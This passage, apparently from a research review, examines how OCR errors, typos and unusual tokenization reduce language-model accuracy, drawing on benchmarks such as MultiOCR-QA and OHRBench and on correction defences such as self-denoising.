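A wrong character can make a search miss a passage or make the model's answer wrong. Suppose a scanned report contains the line "Returns in July 2010: 418". If the OCR software reads "Retums", a search for "returns" may miss the passage, and the model never receives it. If the software reads 418 as 478, the search still finds the passage, but the model gives the wrong number, and nothing in the text looks suspicious.

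A mistake in the first step can do as much damage even if the software reads every character correctly. For example, reading straight across two columns produces sentences that make no sense.

### Raw and corrected text from the same pages

In *MultiOCR-QA*, Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2025) tested the reading step on its own, using old newspapers, books and manuscripts that had both raw OCR output and a corrected version. A language model wrote about 60,000 questions from the corrected text. Six models with 7 billion parameters or more then answered them, once with the corrected passage in the prompt and once with the raw one.

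The last two columns of the table give the share of responses that contained the expected answer word for word, averaged over the six models.

| Language | Characters wrong | Words wrong | Corrected text | Raw OCR text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.9% | 25.9% | 56.8% | 50.7% |
| French | 5.2% | 19.0% | 53.1% | 42.4% |
| German | 28.2% | 87.1% | 14.7% | 5.4% |

The German results are close to useless. Native speakers rated the correctness of the answers at 1.59 out of 5 because the supposedly corrected text was full of errors.

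Real OCR errors lowered the score by 10.7 points in French and 6.1 points in English, even though the French text had fewer errors. One possible reason is that the expected answers were longer in French (an average of 3.1 words, against 2.1 in English), which leaves more room for an error to fall inside the answer.

The English loss may also be too low. Most of the English questions come from a newspaper collection whose text GPT-3.5 had corrected. On 513 English questions whose text people had corrected, Gemma-2 27B's score fell from 58.1% to 46.2%, a loss of 11.9 points, compared with 4.0 points on the full English set.

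In some of these failures, the model copied a misprint. One German answer repeated the scanner's "Bürgermeistet" for "Bürgermeister" (mayor), which a reader would understand but a word-for-word comparison rejects. BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, fell by only 1% to 2% in French and 2% to 5% in English, but it can give a fairly high score to an answer with the wrong name or date.

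The simulated OCR errors in the previous section replaced characters with look-alikes, but the raw text here also has many missing or extra characters. These account for about 40% of the edits needed to correct the English passages and about two thirds of those needed for the French. The simulated error rates were more realistic, at about 5% to 35% of words. That range covers the English and French averages here, although these pages are old and often damaged.

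### Errors that start with the layout

Some character errors come from the layout step, which finds the lines of text on a page. *Reading Beyond OCR Noise* (Deshpande, Mondal and colleagues, 2026) used existing scans of the Punjab legislature's records, which mix three languages and often have several columns. On 20 pages that the team had transcribed by hand, they ran the same character recogniser after two layout programs. With the weaker program, 11.0% of the characters were wrong, and with the better one, 4.3%, so finding the lines more accurately removed about 60% of the character errors. A simulation that swaps single letters leaves out this source of error.

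Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that made E-Bench, measured the effects of such failures in *OCR Hinders RAG*. Their benchmark, OHRBench, has 8,498 questions about 8,561 pages from textbooks, contracts, financial reports and other documents. It records whether each answer comes from plain text, a table, a formula, a chart, or a paragraph that the layout splits in two. Questions about split paragraphs test whether the software restored the reading order.

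The table compares perfect transcriptions with the output of two OCR systems. MinerU handles layout and recognition in separate steps, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B is a general vision-language model. The scores measure word overlap between the answer and the expected answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Source of the answer | Perfect text | MinerU | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 45.0 | 41.4 | 40.6 |
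| Table | 34.6 | 28.5 | 31.1 |
| Chart | 32.9 | 9.3 | 19.0 |
| Split paragraph | 18.7 | 17.8 | 8.8 |
| All questions | 36.1 | 30.0 | 31.1 |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B did best overall but still lost 14% of the score. On plain text, where character errors are the main danger, both it and MinerU lost 10% or less. The largest losses came from failures other than character errors. MinerU can't read charts, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B often failed to rejoin split paragraphs and lost more than half its score on questions involving them.

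The scores are low even with perfect text, partly because the system used small language models and gave them only the two best-matching passages. The same errors might lower a stronger system's scores by a larger or smaller amount.

Zhang and colleagues also separated two kinds of noise. "Semantic noise" means mistakes in recognising the content. They produced it by adding stains, watermarks and other damage to page images until a second annotator could no longer tell the images from naturally damaged pages, then running three OCR systems on them. "Formatting noise" means harmless differences in markup, such as extra commands for bold type or a table written in a different format.

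Severe semantic noise, meaning errors in the content, cut the performance of most search programs and language models by nearly half. Formatting noise, meaning untidy markup, hardly affected questions about plain text, but it lowered search performance by up to 12.7% on tables, formulas and charts. The semantic noise result doesn't isolate the effect of character errors, because that noise includes broken tables and lost lines as well as misread letters.

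Edit distance, the usual measure of OCR quality, was a poor predictor of answer quality. MinerU's text was closer to the perfect transcription than the text from Marker, a similar program, but searches of Marker's text found more of the evidence (56.6% against 50.1%).

### Eleven kinds of difficult document

The benchmark in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, May 2026) tests this mismatch further on 570 business documents, mostly of eleven kinds that cause trouble in practice, such as receipts, watermarked pages and tables that run over a page break. Ten OCR systems transcribed the documents. A fixed search program then found passages, GPT-5 answered questions about them, and another model graded the answers.

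The team plotted OCR accuracy against answer accuracy, both averaged over the OCR systems, and divided the document types into four regimes:

| Regime | Example | OCR accuracy | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | Documents in different fonts | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| The language model compensates | Watermarked pages | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Both low | Very wide pages, such as project charts | 28.1% | 49.1% |
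| High OCR accuracy, poor answers | Text whose styling carries meaning | 82.9% | 53.0% |

The two percentages measure different things, so the size of the gap between them means little, but their ranking is more informative. When watermarks garbled scattered characters, GPT-5 could usually work out the answer from the rest of the page. It did much worse when the software had lost the page's structure.

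The benchmark's most striking result, in the last row, comes from lost formatting rather than character errors. In the team's example, a contract's delivery deadline has "ninety (90)" crossed out and replaced with "sixty (60)" days. The OCR software reads every character correctly but drops the strikethrough, so the text becomes "ninety (90) sixty (60) days", and the language model's answer attributes the conflict to careless drafting.

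The choice of questions also makes this gap larger. GPT-5 wrote the questions for most document types, but people wrote the ones for styled text and deliberately asked about underlined, bold or red passages. Nobody could answer those questions from a plain transcription. The 53.0% therefore shows what happens when a user needs the styling, but it is little evidence of how often users need it.

Sun and colleagues also traced where the failures occurred by comparing the output of one OCR system, PaddleOCR-VL, with perfect text. For very long pages, the share of necessary evidence found by the search fell by 21.8 points and answer accuracy fell by 20.2, so most of the damage probably happened in the search. For styled text, the share of evidence found fell by only 10.6 points, but answer accuracy fell by 41.2. The search usually found the right passage, but the model misread it because the styling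 was gone.

The choice of OCR software made the biggest difference for old Chinese books, which have vertical columns, traditional characters and woodblock print. With the same pages, questions and answering model, accuracy ranged from 8.63% using transcriptions by GPT-4o to 83.45% using those by HunyuanOCR, a model specialised in reading documents. How much OCR errors reduce accuracy here depends so heavily on the software that a general figure would make little sense.

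The benchmark's baseline is uncertain because the paper gives answer accuracy on perfect text as 100% for every document type in one comparison and as 89.76% on average in another. The second figure is easier to believe. Compared with it, OCR lowered average accuracy by 16.2 points, to 73.54%. The team chose the documents for their difficulty, so OCR should lower accuracy less on ordinary office pages.

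### Does better transcription fix the search?

Asenov, Goldwater and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval or Representation?* that poor transcription explains much of the apparent weakness of older search programs. They tested one such program, BM25, which ranks pages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. They changed only the text it searched, using four transcription systems and various ways of preparing the words, and counted how often the right page was among the top five.

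Better transcription raised this number by up to 8.9 percentage points on average across 15 languages, and by up to 31.1 points on pages that were mostly figures. The team concludes that improving transcription alone closes most of the gap between BM25 and newer programs that search page images directly.

"Alone" is too strong, because the 8.9 points also include the effect of reducing words to their basic forms, which lets a search for one form of a word find the others. In Czech, Slovenian and Croatian, that step often mattered more than the choice of OCR system, while in Arabic, Japanese and Vietnamese the OCR system mattered more. The team also used the test results to pick the best settings for each language, so a new user should expect somewhat smaller gains. Most of the 31.1 points came from adding descriptions of the figures, which correcting misread characters could not have supplied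 because that content was never text.

In the Punjab records, better transcription barely helped the search. Deshpande and colleagues searched the archive with text from four OCR systems, whose word accuracy on the 20 test pages ranged from 80% to almost 90%. The right document was among the top three results for 92.0% to 93.5% of 200 questions, depending on the system. A passage contains many words, so a search can succeed even if one in five is wrong. Errors matter more when the model reads the passage to answer the question, because the answer often depends on a single name or number. The team didn't compare answer quality across the four systems.

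### How people mistype

The best data on typing comes from two large online experiments in which volunteers were asked to copy 15 English sentences as quickly and accurately as they could. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) covers physical keyboards, and *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019) covers phones.

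| | Physical keyboard | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 168,960 | 37,370 |
| Characters wrong in the finished sentence | 1.17% | 2.34% |
| Share of errors: wrong character | 53% | 55.6% |
| Share of errors: missing character | 26% | 33.3% |
| Share of errors: extra character | 21% | 11.1% |

The keyboard shares come from a sample of 783 people and include mistakes that they later fixed. About 6% of all key presses on physical keyboards were corrections. Phone users made fewer corrections and left twice as many errors, perhaps because moving the cursor on a phone is awkward. Autocorrect didn't clearly improve accuracy. People who used it left 2.4% of characters wrong, compared with 2.3% for people who used no typing aids.

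Neither study has a category for swapped letters, although swaps did the most damage in several of the experiments described earlier and make up 28% of MulTypo's errors. In the Korean collection of real errors, only 3.9% were letters out of order. If swaps are that rare in English too, simulations with many swaps exaggerate the harm.

To compare these rates with those in the experiments, they have to be converted from characters to words. If errors fell independently, the share of five-letter words with at least one error would be:

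- physical keyboard: 1 − (1 − 0.0117)⁵ ≈ 5.7%
- phone: 1 − (1 − 0.0234)⁵ ≈ 11.2%

Real errors often cluster in the same word, so the true shares of words affected are probably a little lower. The mildest conditions in the experiments, with typos in 5% or 10% of words, are therefore realistic, but the harsher ones are not. On physical keyboards, 90% of participants left less than 2.66% of characters wrong, which would affect about 13% of five-letter words by the same calculation. Very few people would reach MulTypo's middle setting of 40 typos per 100 words, let alone 70.

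Copying a sentence differs from writing to a chatbot. The participants had come to a website to test their typing and knew it would score their errors. Someone asking a chatbot a quick question has less reason to correct a typo. But people who copy a text sometimes misremember it, and the studies count those slips as errors too.

### Typos in real prompts

Counts of typos in logged chatbot conversations are hard to find. The ShareGPT survey doesn't report typing errors separately.

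*PromptSet* (2024) gives a more specific estimate, but for prompts that programmers had written into their software. A spell checker flagged close to 28,000 words. Removing capitalised words and words with underscores, which are mostly names and code, left 16,989. Two of the researchers checked 200 of the remaining words by hand and found that only 33% to 40% were real mistakes. They estimate from this that there is about one typo for every eight prompts.

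The share of prompts with a typo would be lower than one in eight if some prompts contain several typos, and higher if the spell checker missed many typos that form real words. A typo in this kind of prompt may matter more than one in a chat message because the software sends the same text every time it runs.

The hand check also shows why typos in chat logs are hard to count. Most of the words the spell checker flagged were not typos, and chat messages are just as full of names, code and slang.

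Researchers who test chatbots with simulated users, which are language models playing the part of a person, have found the same gap. *TRACER* (2026) reports that typos and unfinished sentences are common in real conversations but often missing from simulated ones, which helps judges spot the simulations. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) uses a grammar checker to compare the number of errors in real and simulated messages. Some simulations exaggerate the errors instead. One simulated user in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) is told to make frequent typos and never correct them, although real typists constantly correct theirs.

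### Collections of real misspellings

Large collections of real misspellings exist, but they come from edited text. The *GitHub Typo Corpus* (2019) contains more than 350,000 corrections in over 15 languages from a website where programmers share code. It mixes typing slips with spelling and grammar mistakes, and includes only errors that somebody noticed and fixed.

Many misspellings are not typing errors. *NoiseQA* (2021) started from 4,518 common misspellings listed on Wikipedia and kept those that a slip on the keyboard could explain, such as "adn" for "and". It dropped those that sound like the correct word, such as "artical", because their writers probably didn't know the spelling. This left 1,742, or 39%. These figures count distinct misspellings, so they don't show which kind people make more often.

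Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi built WikiTypo, the collection of misspellings that produced lower scores than MulTypo in an earlier comparison, for *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025). They searched the edit history of 320,000 Wikipedia pages for words that an editor had changed by a single character. They replaced 9% to 15% of the words in two tests with these misspellings and gave the tests to nine older models, all trained on clean examples of the tasks.

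On XNLI, which the MulTypo study also used, the models lost an average of 4.4 to 6.5 points across the languages. They lost less than one point when classifying short requests, such as asking to hear an album. The XNLI examples are about three times as long, so they contained about three times as many errors, but the task also depends more on exact wording.

Even these errors are only partly real, because people made the misspellings but a program chose where to put them. The one-character rule also allows changes that are not typos. In a published French example, "Je veux" (I want) becomes "Je veut", a grammar mistake, and in a German one, "hören" (to hear) becomes "hörten" (heard).

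### What comes with the errors

Real errors usually occur in text that is difficult for other reasons. Badly scanned pages tend to be old, with unusual vocabulary, faded ink and crowded columns, and a model may do poorly on them even with a perfect transcription. Piryani and colleagues sorted their passages by how many errors of each kind they contained and concluded that substitutions do the most harm in English and French. But passages with many substitutions also differ from the others in age, print and perhaps length, and any of these differences could lower the score. Their comparison of raw and corrected text is much stronger evidence, because the page and the question stay the same.

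The slowest tenth of typists in a study by Dhakal and colleagues left 1.78% of characters wrong, compared with 0.71% for the fastest tenth. Slow typists may also write shorter messages, leave out details or be less fluent in English, so if a chatbot gave them worse answers, typos might not be the cause.

A fair test would compare a model's answers to logged messages with its answers to the same messages with only the typing errors corrected. But whoever corrected them would sometimes have to guess what the writer meant.

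## Why character errors do damage, and what repairs it

A model may answer a mistyped question wrongly for several reasons. Researchers have proposed three main explanations, which make different predictions:

- Fragmentation: the tokenizer splits the misspelt word into pieces the model cannot use. If so, cutting a correctly spelled word into odd pieces should do about as much harm as misspelling it.
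- Unfamiliarity: the model saw too few such errors in training. If so, rare errors should do more harm than common ones, and practice should help.
- Lost information: the edit destroys something that no reader could work out. If so, no repair should help.

More than one of these can apply to the same prompt. A reader can still tell what word "Returna" was meant to be, but if a slip turns 2010 into 2019, nothing in the text reveals the mistake. The earlier evidence for fragmentation, HIVE's token counts and E-Bench's attention maps, cannot show whether fragmentation itself does the damage, because the spelling and the tokens changed together in both studies.

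### The same text in different pieces

A tokenizer always splits a text the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows many other splits. The word "cat" could reach the model as one token, as "c" and "at", or as three letters. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models correctly spelled prompts in randomly chosen splits, although the models had trained only on the tokenizer's normal splits. The table shows how much of their original score the models kept, averaged over 20 tests.

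| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Fragmentation therefore does harm even when every letter is right. But the better models lost fairly little, even though the new splits affected most words in a prompt. On GSM8K, random splits lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 11.7 points. In the two runs by Zhu and colleagues described earlier, neighbouring-key errors in 10% of the words lowered the same model's score by 18.0 and 5.2 points. The two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but a misspelt word seems to lower the score several times as much as an oddly split one.

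The losses are larger outside English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports a similar test in 27 languages. Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8% of its score, Qwen3-8B 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B 9.9%. Unusual splits did the most harm in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces.

In the MulTypo study, typos did much more harm in some languages than in others. For Bengali, a shortage of training text is a more likely cause than typos breaking up whole-word tokens. Qwen's tokenizer already cuts Bengali almost into single characters, so there are few whole-word tokens for a typo to break, yet Qwen lost far more of its score to typos in Bengali than in French.

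### Odd splits compared with typos

*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* tested the model OLMo-2 7B Instruct with both odd token splits and typos on HumanEval's 164 programming problems. The team gave each token a 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% chance of a new split and made 30 versions of each problem at each rate, for a total of 151 including the original. They made the typo versions similarly, with one typo in each chosen token. The model always picked its most probable next token, so only the input varied.

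The score is the chance that at least one of k randomly drawn versions leads to a working program:

pass(k) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of versions, c is the number that succeed, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of four versions succeeds, the chance that two draws include it is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. With one draw, the formula reduces to c/n, which is ordinary accuracy.

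The typo versions succeeded more often than the odd splits at every value of k, and their average failure rate was lower. If the odd splits had done less harm than the typos, the difference would have suggested how much harm the wrong letters do by themselves.

So a change of tokens alone can do more harm than typos. But the experiment doesn't show how much of a typo's damage comes from its tokens, because the random splits altered the tokens more than the typos did. One wrong letter usually breaks a token into a few pieces, whereas a random split can reduce it to single letters, and the resplit prompts had more tokens than the mistyped ones. The team also put typos only in each problem's English description, while the new splits seem to have covered the program code as well.

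The team suggests that prompts with typos succeed more often because visible changes make the model's solutions more varied. Variety helps when the model gets several attempts, but it doesn't explain the lower average failure rate. The simpler explanation is that these typos did less damage.

The same study also compared the model's internal values for altered and unaltered prompts at different points in training. For both typos and odd splits, the average difference shrank over time in every layer except the last, where it grew. The model was learning to treat the variants alike, even though its training text contained only normal splits. A model therefore does not always need to train on the exact form of an error to learn to handle it. Zheng and colleagues suggest one possible reason: ordinary text already contains related words that share no tokens, so a model benefits from learning how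 its tokens are spelled.

### How a model puts a word back together

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal values of three models as they read questions one character at a time. At each layer, it compares these values with the learned values for every token in the model's vocabulary and lists the five best matches at each position. The recovery score is the share of the question's normal tokens that appear in those lists. The table gives the score for the best layer and the accuracy on an easy science test.

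| Model | Accuracy, normal tokens | Accuracy, single characters | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 93.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | 52.8% | 69.9% |

The team tested whether the models used the recovered words by subtracting the part of the internal values that represented each word. Accuracy fell sharply when the subtraction began in the early layers, but hardly changed when it began later. Stopping the letters of a word from exchanging information in the early layers also lowered word recovery and accuracy.

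This is good evidence that models can use the pieces by rebuilding words from them. But the recovery score doesn't explain why some models are more robust than others. Llama-3.2-3B recovered more tokens than Qwen2.5-7B and still lost about 15 times as many points. Yang and colleagues find that early recovery is associated with robustness within a model family, but they can't explain the differences between families.

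The letters in that experiment were all correct, but with "returna" the model has to find a word that the letters don't quite spell. Zheng and colleagues provide some evidence that models treat odd splits and misspellings alike. Llama-3.1-8B repeated oddly split words correctly 92.0% of the time. But when shown a real misspelling and an oddly split correct word, it identified the misspelling only 55.8% of the time, barely better than guessing.

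The version of the model without chat training also recognised the words but wrote garbled answers, apparently because it was imitating perceived errors in the prompt. Training on example conversations largely fixed this. Some of the damage in older or untuned models may therefore come from copying a careless style rather than misunderstanding the question.

### Neurons and attention heads that respond to typos

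*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) compared typos with odd token splits under more closely matched conditions. Models were given a dictionary definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word it defines, "cygnet". A second version of each definition added one letter or digit to its most important word, as in "youneg", which the tokenizer split into "you" and "neg". A third version kept the correct spelling but split the word into the same number of tokens as the typo, such as "y" and "oung".

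The team then scored each neuron, a single unit in the model's network:

Δ = s(typo) − max( s(clean), s(split) )

Here, s is the neuron's average activity for that version of the input. A high score means the neuron responds more to the misspelling than to either the normal text or the odd split. The team called the top 0.5% "typo neurons" and tested the effect of switching them off in three sizes of Gemma 2.

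| Model | Clean | One typo | Clean, typo neurons off | One typo, typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 86% | 84% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 93% | 93% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 95% | 96% | 91% |

Accuracy on clean text is 100% because the team kept only definitions that each model could already solve. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons changed accuracy by no more than 3 points.

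The neurons clearly matter, but the name "typo neurons" overstates how specific they are to typos. Switching them off lowered accuracy on clean definitions at least as much as on mistyped ones. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that the neurons also process grammar and word forms in general. Their method can't distinguish a neuron that repairs a typo from one that the typo disturbs, and they ran each experiment only once.

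Attention heads are the parts of a model that draw information from other tokens. The evidence that some of them specialize in typos is weaker still. The heads that changed most when a typo appeared spread their attention widely over the text. But in the two larger models, switching off these "typo heads" did less damage than switching off random heads. The 27B model's accuracy on mistyped definitions fell to 67% with typo heads off and 33% with random heads off.

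The three models in the table share a tokenizer, but one typo lowered the smallest model's score by 14 points and the largest model's by only 5. The tokenizer alone doesn't determine the damage, because a larger model can make better use of the same sort of tokens.

### Scrambled letters and replaced letters

In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of broken tokens from that of lost information. They scrambled the letters of every word in recent news sentences, turning "Jon Rahm won the" into "oJn amRh wno het". This broke up nearly all the familiar tokens but kept every letter. GPT-4 restored the sentences so well that their edit distance from the originals fell by 95%.

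The team also asked multiple-choice questions about 346 such passages. To find out how well a model did with almost no usable text, they replaced the letters with random ones. They then calculated how much of the passage's value survived scrambling:

relative performance = (scrambled − replaced) / (original − replaced)

The measure takes how much more accurate a model is with scrambled letters than with random ones, and divides that by how much more accurate it is with the original passage than with random letters. A model that scores 90% with the original, 50% with random letters and 80% with scrambled ones gets 30/40, or 75%. GPT-4 reached 87.8%.

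Older models did much worse. On a set of algebra problems, scrambling the question but not its numbers or the solved examples lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 66.9% to 64.2% and GPT-3.5's from 52.8% to 29.9%. Both models received the same information, so GPT-3.5's larger loss came from its weaker ability to read scrambled text.

Cao and colleagues couldn't tell why GPT-4 did so well. They suggest the cause may be its size, a training corpus full of errors, or training tasks that required restoring damaged text.

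The result also fits HIVE's finding that swapped letters did less harm than wrong ones at the same edit distance. Zhu and colleagues found larger losses from swaps, but these may come partly from swapped digits, which Cao and colleagues avoided by leaving numbers intact.

### Models that read bytes

Using bytes instead of word tokens can prevent fragmentation. With ByT5's byte-level tokenizer, a wrong letter changes one symbol and leaves its neighbours unchanged. If fragmentation caused most of the damage, a model with this tokenizer should lose much less accuracy than models that use word tokens.

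Altıntaş and colleagues could test this fairly because their 14 models, each with about a billion parameters, differ only in their tokenizers. The table gives the performance drop rate on three groups of altered questions. "Noise" covers typos, OCR errors, homoglyphs and faulty spacing, and "spelling and grammar" covers common misspellings and learners' mistakes.

| Tokenizer | Noise, English | Noise, other languages | Spelling and grammar, English |
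|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (bytes) | 14% | 18% | 4% |
| TokenMonster | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| Average of all 14 | 15% | 21% | 11% |

ByT5's advantage on noise is small, at 1 point in English and 3 in the other languages. Three of the other tokenizers did better on English noise, including TokenMonster, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, but ByT5 had the smallest loss on spelling and grammar. The general-knowledge part of the test has only 40 basic questions, so small gaps between tokenizers mean little.

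This is probably the strongest evidence against fragmentation as the main cause, at least for English. However, the ByT5 model was trained on about 100 gigabytes of text, while the one with Gemma-2's tokenizer was trained on 471, because both got the same number of tokens and a byte holds less text than a word. With equal amounts of text, the ByT5 model might have handled character errors better.

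Byte-level reading makes the input about 4.7 times as long as with Gemma-2's tokenizer, according to the same figures for this mixture of languages, and longer input makes a model more expensive to run. A user also can't switch an existing chatbot to bytes, because developers choose the tokenizer before training.

### Asking the model to correct its instructions

A corrector works only from the damaged text. If its correction restores the right answer, either the damaged text still contained the necessary information or the corrector supplied it from general knowledge. Repairs are therefore useful both in practice and for testing explanations of why character errors do damage.

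Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, compared several repairs for Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large on three classification tasks. They first attacked the instructions in two ways. One attack used DeepWordBug's misspellings, as in "Evaluane the sentiment", and the other used TextFooler's word substitutions, such as "emotion" for "sentiment". Each attack added the most harmful edit it found at each step until it reached a limit on the number of trials. Both left very common words and class names unchanged.

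The team tried these defences:

- Self-denoising: the model restores the instruction, guided by a few examples, before using it. A repeated version does this up to five times and stops when nothing changes.
- Trained corrector: the same repeated method, with a model trained on 2,900 pairs of damaged and clean texts.
- Ensembling: the model writes several corrected instructions, answers with each, and takes a majority vote.
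- Representation alignment: extra training makes the model's internal values for a damaged instruction resemble those for the clean one.
- Perplexity smoothing: a program replaces important words with others that make the sentence more predictable.

The table gives the performance drop rate that remained with each defence, averaged over both models and all three tasks.

| Defence | Misspellings | Word substitutions |
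|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| Self-denoising | 1.6% | 13.0% |
| Repeated self-denoising | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Trained corrector | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Ensembling | 3.7% | 13.0% |
| Representation alignment | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Perplexity smoothing | 11.0% | 18.2% |

Agrawal and colleagues rank the trained corrector first because it reduced the average drop rate by 59.2%. For misspellings alone, plain self-denoising did better, removing 79% of the drop. The trained corrector may also have had an advantage, because some of its training pairs came from PromptRobust, which supplied the test instructions.

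The success of self-denoising is evidence against two of the explanations. The models could usually restore the misspelt words when that was their only task, so the pieces were usable and the information was still there. They often failed to restore the words while also carrying out the main task. Self-denoising removed only a quarter of the loss from word substitutions, since a correctly spelled word is hard to recognise as an error.

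Self-denoising adds little computation here because a service can correct a fixed instruction once and reuse it for every input. Ensembling needs much more because the model has to answer every question several times. None of the defences noticeably lowered accuracy when the instruction was clean. Perplexity smoothing made the damage worse, which suggests that predictable wording does not make up for wrong words.

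### Correcting each question

Users' questions differ, so a service has to correct each one separately. *Robustness of Prompting* (Mu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage method for this. First, a language model corrects the question, using an instruction that another model has written from examples of damaged and clean questions. The answering model then receives the corrected question and a second automatically written instruction on how to solve it.

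The team had GPT-4o add character errors to questions from six sets of mathematics problems while keeping them understandable to people. GPT-3.5 scored 84.3% on the original questions. Shuffled or wrong letters lowered its accuracy to 77.5%, and the method raised it back to 82.2%. Look-alike symbols lowered accuracy to 76.0%, and the method raised it to 82.3%.

Most of the benefit came from the correction. For shuffled and wrong letters, the team tested the stages separately on three of the sets:

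| Method | AQUA | GSM8K | SingleEq |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 57.9% | 69.1% | 89.2% |
| Correction only | 61.0% | 73.8% | 94.7% |
| Both stages | 63.0% | 73.9% | 95.3% |
| Correct and answer in one step | 53.2% | 69.1% | 83.7% |

Correction alone gave about five sixths of the full gain. Asking the model to correct and answer in a single step did not help on one set and made results worse on the other two. This agrees with the self-denoising results, in which the models also corrected the text as a separate task. However, Mu and colleagues give GPT-4o as an example of a correcting model, so some of the gain may come from a stronger model helping a weaker one.

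Stronger answering models have less to gain from the method. On AQUA, a set of algebra questions, shuffled and wrong letters lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only 0.4 points, and the method raised it by 2.4. The method lowered the accuracy of o3-mini, a small reasoning model, by 0.4 points, or one question out of 254. Both models are now old, so a current chatbot may gain even less.

The method used 1.74 to 3.00 times as many tokens per question as plain prompting. Those figures include the tokens used once to write the instructions, spread over only 254 questions. Without those tokens, the multiple for shuffled and wrong letters falls from 2.4 to about 1.3, which is closer to what a service handling many questions would see. Mu and colleagues give clean accuracy only for plain prompting, so we don't know how much their method lowers accuracy on clean questions. In the earlier re-pass experiment,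 that loss ranged from zero to more than 5 points, depending on the correcting model.

### When the correction is wrong

An ordinary spell checker takes far less computation than a second call to a language model, but it ignores context. Mu and colleagues tested one that replaces each unknown word with the most common dictionary word within two edits. It did worse than their own method in all six comparisons. It raised accuracy in five of them, but in the sixth it lowered accuracy on simple equation problems from 89.2% to 86.4%. They attribute the drop to the spell checker changing specialised words and handling special characters poorly.

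Automatic correction can also introduce errors into names and code. Most of the words a spell checker flagged in the PromptSet study were not mistakes, so correcting them automatically would have added errors to the prompts. A service can reduce this risk by exempting code, capitalised words and known product names, but it will then miss typos in them.

Errors in numbers are harder to repair, because a dictionary doesn't help and a language model can only guess the original number unless the rest of the text determines it. The lost-information explanation holds best for these errors. When the text doesn't determine the number, a careful corrector should leave it unchanged, ask the user, or check the scanned page.

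### Training on damaged text

If unfamiliarity causes the damage, training on errors should reduce it without extra model calls. Few published tests cover recent chat models, and their results are modest. In Agrawal and colleagues' comparison, representation alignment, which trained the answering model on damaged instructions, recovered about 31% of the performance lost to misspellings, much less than asking the model to correct them first. HIVE's adapter, trained on spoken wording rather than typos, either lowered accuracy on clean questions or failed to help.

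Training works better against unusual token splits. Ghosh and Jyothi trained small adapters on correctly spelled text split in many different ways, which made the models less sensitive to unusual splits. Training on English alone also helped in other languages, so the models had learned something more general than a list of new token sequences. But the text contained no misspellings, so a model that can read "returns" however it is split may still misread "returna".
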